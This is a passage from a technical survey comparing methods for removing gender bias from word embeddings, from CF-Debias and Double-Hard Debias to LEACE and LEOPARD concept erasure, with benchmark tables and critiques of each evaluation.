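The linear version has the same weakness as a projection. In the earlier example of four occupations, "nurse" has the vector (−0.5, −0.7), where the first coordinate is the gender direction. If its counterfactual is (0.5, −0.7), the midpoint of the two is (0, −0.7), the same vector that removing the gender direction would give. The second coordinate still separates "nurse" and "receptionist" from "carpenter" and "mechanic". To remove that difference too, either the counterfactual must also differ in the second coordinate or the encoder must already have moved the difference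 into z(g).

The first loss also depends heavily on having word pairs that differ only in gender. The GN-GloVe lists include "governors" and "governesses", and forcing these two words to share a z(s) pushes the difference between politics and teaching into z(g). This problem is milder in GN-GloVe because its objective never requires paired words to be equal in w(a).

Shin and colleagues report these results on SemBias, where the figures are percentages of items on which the definition pair won:

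| | English, all 440 | English, 40 unseen | Spanish | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 80.2 | 57.5 | 71.0 | 80.4 |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7 | 75.0 | – | – |
| CF-Debias | 98.2 | 80.0 | 78.9 | 83.0 |
| CF-Debias-LA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.3 | 85.1 |
| CF-Debias-KA | 92.0 | 62.5 | 80.4 | 84.3 |

The linear version's perfect English score is better evidence than GN-GloVe's perfect score on seed pairs, because it includes the 40 items whose pairs were not used in training. But those items contain only two definition pairs between them. In Spanish, the linear version did slightly worse than untreated vectors, and no variant is best in all three languages.

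On WEAT, the effect size for careers and family fell from 1.61 to 0.65 with the basic version and to −0.09 with the linear one, while GN-GloVe's was 1.64. These numbers aren't comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, who used first names, because Shin and colleagues measured associations with masculine and feminine words, which debiasing methods handle more easily.

Eighteen people also judged 84 analogies that the vectors produced. The average score for freedom from gender bias rose from 0.45 with GloVe to 0.64 with the linear version, but the score for whether the analogy made sense fell from 0.88 to 0.68. The kernelised version scored 0.62 for freedom from bias and 0.74 for making sense. F1 for tagging fell much less, by 0.1 to 0.3%, compared with 0.6% for GN-GloVe.

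To test whether gender could still be recovered, Shin and colleagues repeated the clustering test with 1,000 words and found the lowest accuracy with the kernelised version. They did not train a classifier on the finished vectors, which would be a more demanding test for this kind of method. Kaneko and Bollegala cite a 2018 finding by Elazar and Goldberg that even when the network an encoder trains against can no longer predict an attribute, a new classifier can still recover it, perhaps because the first network was too weak.

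CF-Debias also doesn't let users choose whether to keep or drop the gender part of a vector, which GN-GloVe does. It separates gender only inside the autoencoder, then decodes the published vectors into 300 coordinates that mix gender with other information. Someone with the trained encoder could instead publish z(s) and z(g) side by side, which would be a post-processing version of GN-GloVe's two-part vector. The published tests don't cover such vectors, but training takes only about two hours on one graphics processor, so they would be quick to test.

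### Double-Hard Debias

Wang and colleagues kept the projection from Hard Debias but added a step before it. They started from the finding that word frequency distorts the gender direction. Earlier work had found that the directions along which word vectors vary most partly encode frequency, so Wang and colleagues looked for one of these directions to remove.

The method takes a vector file, the ten standard gendered pairs, and a list of gendered words to leave alone. It works as follows:

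1. Subtract the average vector from every word and find the principal components of the whole vocabulary.
2. Choose the 500 words with the strongest male lean and the 500 with the strongest female lean.
3. Remove one component from these words, apply Hard Debias and run the clustering test. Repeat for each candidate component.
4. Keep the component whose removal gave the lowest clustering accuracy. Remove it from the whole vocabulary and apply Hard Debias.

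For GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, the best choice was the second component. For word2vec it was the eighth.

With GloVe, the clustering test then matched 55.5% of the 1,000 words with their original gender, compared with 62.1% for Hard Debias alone and 99.7% for GN-GloVe(w_a). With word2vec, accuracy fell from 74.3% for Hard Debias to 52.3%.

The 55.5% overstates the method's success because step 4 picks the component that minimises this score on these same words. The tests with 200 and 2,000 words (51.5% and 59.5%) are only slightly more independent, since they use the same ranking and many of the same words. An and colleagues got 56.3% with separately trained vectors, but presumably used the same selection procedure.

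Step 4 also doesn't measure frequency. It would choose any component whose removal makes k-means worse at separating words by gender, so the good scores don't confirm that frequency was the cause.

Results were mixed on tests that played no part in the selection. Double-Hard Debias had a Type 1 WinoBias gap of 7.7 points, compared with 19.7 for Hard Debias and 10.4 for the stronger version that treats every word. The Type 2 gap fell to 0.9. On WEAT, however, Double-Hard Debias scored almost the same as Hard Debias, with effect sizes for careers and family of 1.53 and 1.55 respectively. Wang and colleagues did not test a trained classifier. Analogy scores hardly changed, but one of the four word-sorting scores fell from 51.2 to 46.7.

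### Pushing neighbours apart, and using definitions

RAN-Debias, by Kumar and colleagues, targets the biased neighbourhoods that GN-GloVe leaves in place. It first uses their dictionary vote to decide which words to treat. For each of these words, gradient descent then looks for a new vector that minimises three quantities:

- Repulsion is the average absolute cosine with those of the word's 100 nearest neighbours that owe more than 5% of their similarity to gender.
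- Attraction grows as the new vector turns away from the old one.
- Neutralisation is the absolute cosine with the gender direction.

Attraction has six eighths of the weight, and the other two terms have one eighth each. "Housekeeper" dropped from the 29th nearest neighbour of "nurse" to the 152nd, while "midwife" stayed second. On SemBias, the method selected the definition pair in 92.8% of items and the stereotype pair in 1.1%.

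Its GIPE score with the 5% threshold was 0.006, compared with 0.015 for Hard-GloVe and 0.052 for GN-GloVe. A low score was almost guaranteed, because GIPE counts the same kind of neighbour that the repulsion term pushes away and uses the same threshold. Without the repulsion term, the score was 0.015, the same as Hard-GloVe's.

Kumar and colleagues did not run a recovery test, but Dawkins's linear classifier still got 95.3% of the labels right. This may be because the program seems to push each word away from where its neighbours used to be. If "nurse" and "receptionist" both move away from the old position of "housekeeper", they can end up near each other in a new place.

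Kaneko and Bollegala's 2021 dictionary-based method needs no list of gendered words. It represents each WordNet definition by a weighted average of its words' vectors. It then trains an encoder with two decoders, one to reconstruct the original vector and the other to reconstruct the definition's vector. The encoder also encodes the part of the original vector that is perpendicular to the definition's vector, and a third loss makes the encoded word perpendicular to the result. The idea is that a definition of "doctor" mentions medicine and not men, so bias should be in the part of the vector that the definition doesn't explain. The method could also apply to race or age.

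The effects on GloVe were small. The share of definition pairs chosen on SemBias rose from 83.0% to 83.4%, and the score on unseen pairs did not change. The WinoBias gap narrowed from 19.9 to 17.4 points, but two WEAT effect sizes rose, from 0.43 to 0.82 for mathematics and art and from 1.21 to 1.44 for science and art. The definitions are not always neutral. Kaneko and Bollegala point out that one WordNet definition of "nurse" is a woman who looks after children. An and colleagues found that the method also fails the clustering test.

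### What linear erasure guarantees

The methods described so far reduce certain measurements of gender, and researchers must test the vectors afterward to find out what remains. Researchers working on concept erasure instead begin by defining what a classifier should be unable to do, then look for the smallest change to the vectors that ensures it.

The input is a set of vectors, each with a label such as "leans male" or "leans female". The labels replace the word lists, but someone still has to produce them, usually by projecting each word's vector onto a gender direction computed from a few word pairs.

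INLP (iterative nullspace projection, from 2020), which Dawkins tested, keeps removing directions until linear classifiers can no longer predict the labels. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), from 2023, does the job in one calculation. Its goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the vector and gives every word the same probability. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the formula as

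r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. (If Σ has no inverse, a generalised inverse takes its place.) Reading from the right, the formula centres the vector, rescales the space so that the words vary equally in every direction, picks out the part that is correlated with the label, and converts it back to the original scale before subtracting it.

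With two groups of words, this simplifies. Let δ be the average vector of the male-leaning words minus that of the female-leaning ones. Then

r(x) = x − [δ·Σ⁻¹(x − μ) / δ·Σ⁻¹δ] δ

Applying this to both group averages makes the difference between them δ − δ = 0. The two groups then have the same average, which is exactly the condition for linear guardedness. J_E is a much weaker constraint, since it only pushes δ towards a right angle with v_g. Among all methods that achieve linear guardedness by shifting and linearly transforming the vectors, LEACE changes them the least, as measured by the average squared distance.

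The four occupations show what this achieves. Their δ is (1.0, 1.2), and LEACE gives

| | Original | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.5, −0.7) | (0.01, −0.09) |
| receptionist | (−0.6, −0.4) | (−0.11, 0.19) |
| carpenter | (0.5, 0.6) | (−0.02, −0.02) |
| mechanic | (0.4, 0.7) | (−0.08, 0.12) |

Both groups now average (−0.05, 0.05), and the rule "negative means female" no longer works on the second coordinate. But the two female-leaning words have the highest and lowest values on that coordinate, and the two male-leaning words are between them. A classifier that can learn "far from 0.05 means female" sorts all four correctly. Even a single cut-off gets three of the four right. This is possible because the guarantee applies to average loss, not to the number of correct answers.

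The same limits apply to real vocabularies, which have thousands of words in hundreds of dimensions. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, write that linear methods protect only against linear classifiers and that non-linear classifiers can readily recover the attribute. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that the guarantee holds for the sample used to compute the averages, but not automatically for new data. A user who fits LEACE on 2,000 words and applies it to 400,000 has no strict guarantee for the rest.

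Within those limits, linear erasure can remove most of the gender information that a linear classifier can detect, which GN-GloVe could not do. INLP, for example, reduced the accuracy of Dawkins's linear classifier almost to chance. A user could also combine the two approaches by applying LEACE to the 299 ordinary coordinates of the released GN-GloVe vectors and leaving w(g) unchanged. Gender would then stay available in w(g), and linear classifiers would detect much less of it in the other coordinates.

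### Erasure against non-linear classifiers

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) tested a stronger method on GloVe vectors. They took 21,996 words from the 150,000 most frequent and labelled them male-leaning, female-leaning or neutral by their projection on a gender direction. Before they applied the method, a neural network recovered the male and female labels with 100% accuracy.

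LEOPARD learns a projection that makes the whole distribution of male-leaning vectors match that of female-leaning ones, whereas LEACE matches only the averages. It measures the mismatch by comparing how similar words are within each group and between the groups. With LEOPARD's similarity function, this measure is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer leaves less gender information.

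In the best version for GloVe, LEACE goes first and LEOPARD then reduces the vectors to 125 dimensions:

| | Male or female (chance 50%) | Three classes (chance 33.3%) | Word similarity, WS353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.70 |
| LEOPARD alone, 75 dimensions | 57.3 | 39.7 | 0.45 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, 125 dimensions | 51.8 | 36.3 | 0.64 |
| FaRM | 52.7 | 36.4 | 0.57 |
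| KRaM | 53.7 | 36.1 | 0.58 |

FaRM and KRaM are earlier non-linear methods. All four methods reduce a non-linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to near chance, which none of the debiasing methods above has been shown to do. They also remove more of the words' meaning than GN-GloVe, whose similarity scores were mostly a little higher than GloVe's. The similarity scores here come from only 196 word pairs, so small differences between the methods mean little.

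The labels come from one gender direction, so the test doesn't rule out recovering gender defined in some other way, such as by people's ratings. Also, a better network might find the labels even if this one fails to.

LEOPARD's projection could also produce a reserved part for gender. By the rotation argument, a user can rotate the vectors so that the dimensions it removes become the last coordinates, and then keep or drop them. For vectors of 300 numbers, the reserved part would have 175 coordinates and the neutral part 125, whereas GN-GloVe reserves only one coordinate. This suggests that gender spreads widely through ordinary vectors, although many of the 175 coordinates surely contain other information too.

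Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, study how much useful information non-linear erasure has to destroy. They remove an attribute gradually and track the loss at each stage. They find that less is lost when the vectors come from more capable models, which separate concepts better to begin with.

Simai and colleagues use an autoencoder whose decoder receives the gender label as a separate input, so the encoder's output doesn't have to contain gender for the decoder to reconstruct the original vector. A second loss penalises any statistical dependence, linear or not, between that output and the label. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the dependence is zero, no classifier can recover gender from the encoder's output, and the output keeps all other information. Decoding with the other label produces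 a counterfactual vector, as in CF-Debias.

The proof assumes that gender is independent of everything else worth keeping. This is doubtful for word vectors, because "breastfeeding" cannot lose every association with women and keep its meaning. Training also only approaches the two ideal conditions. The experiments used vectors from language models, not GloVe. On short biographies encoded by BERT, a classifier's accuracy in predicting gender fell to about 56%, near chance, while accuracy in predicting profession stayed at about 74%. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator's profession accuracy was 56% without profession labels and 61% with them.

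### Comparison with GN-GloVe

In the table, "clustering" means the k-means test and "classifier" means a trained classifier. The clustering figures for the gender-preserving autoencoder and Double-Hard Debias are for 1,000 words.

| Method | Corpus needed | Lists needed | Gender kept or deleted | Recovery of original lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GN-GloVe | yes | over 200 words per gender | kept in w(g), which users can drop | classifier 96.5 to 99.4% |
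| Gender-preserving autoencoder | no | four lists | kept in gendered words | clustering 100% |
| CF-Debias | no | gendered pairs | kept in gendered words | clustering lowest for the KA version; no classifier test |
| Double-Hard Debias | no | ten pairs and a list of gendered words | kept in gendered words | clustering 55.5%; no classifier test |
| RAN-Debias | no | ten pairs, names, a few gendered words and dictionaries | kept in gendered words | linear classifier 95.3% |
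| Dictionary-based debiasing | no | none, only a dictionary | not treated separately | clustering 99.9% |
| INLP | no | labelled words | deleted | linear classifier 52.9% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | no | labelled words | deleted | non-linear classifier 51.8% |
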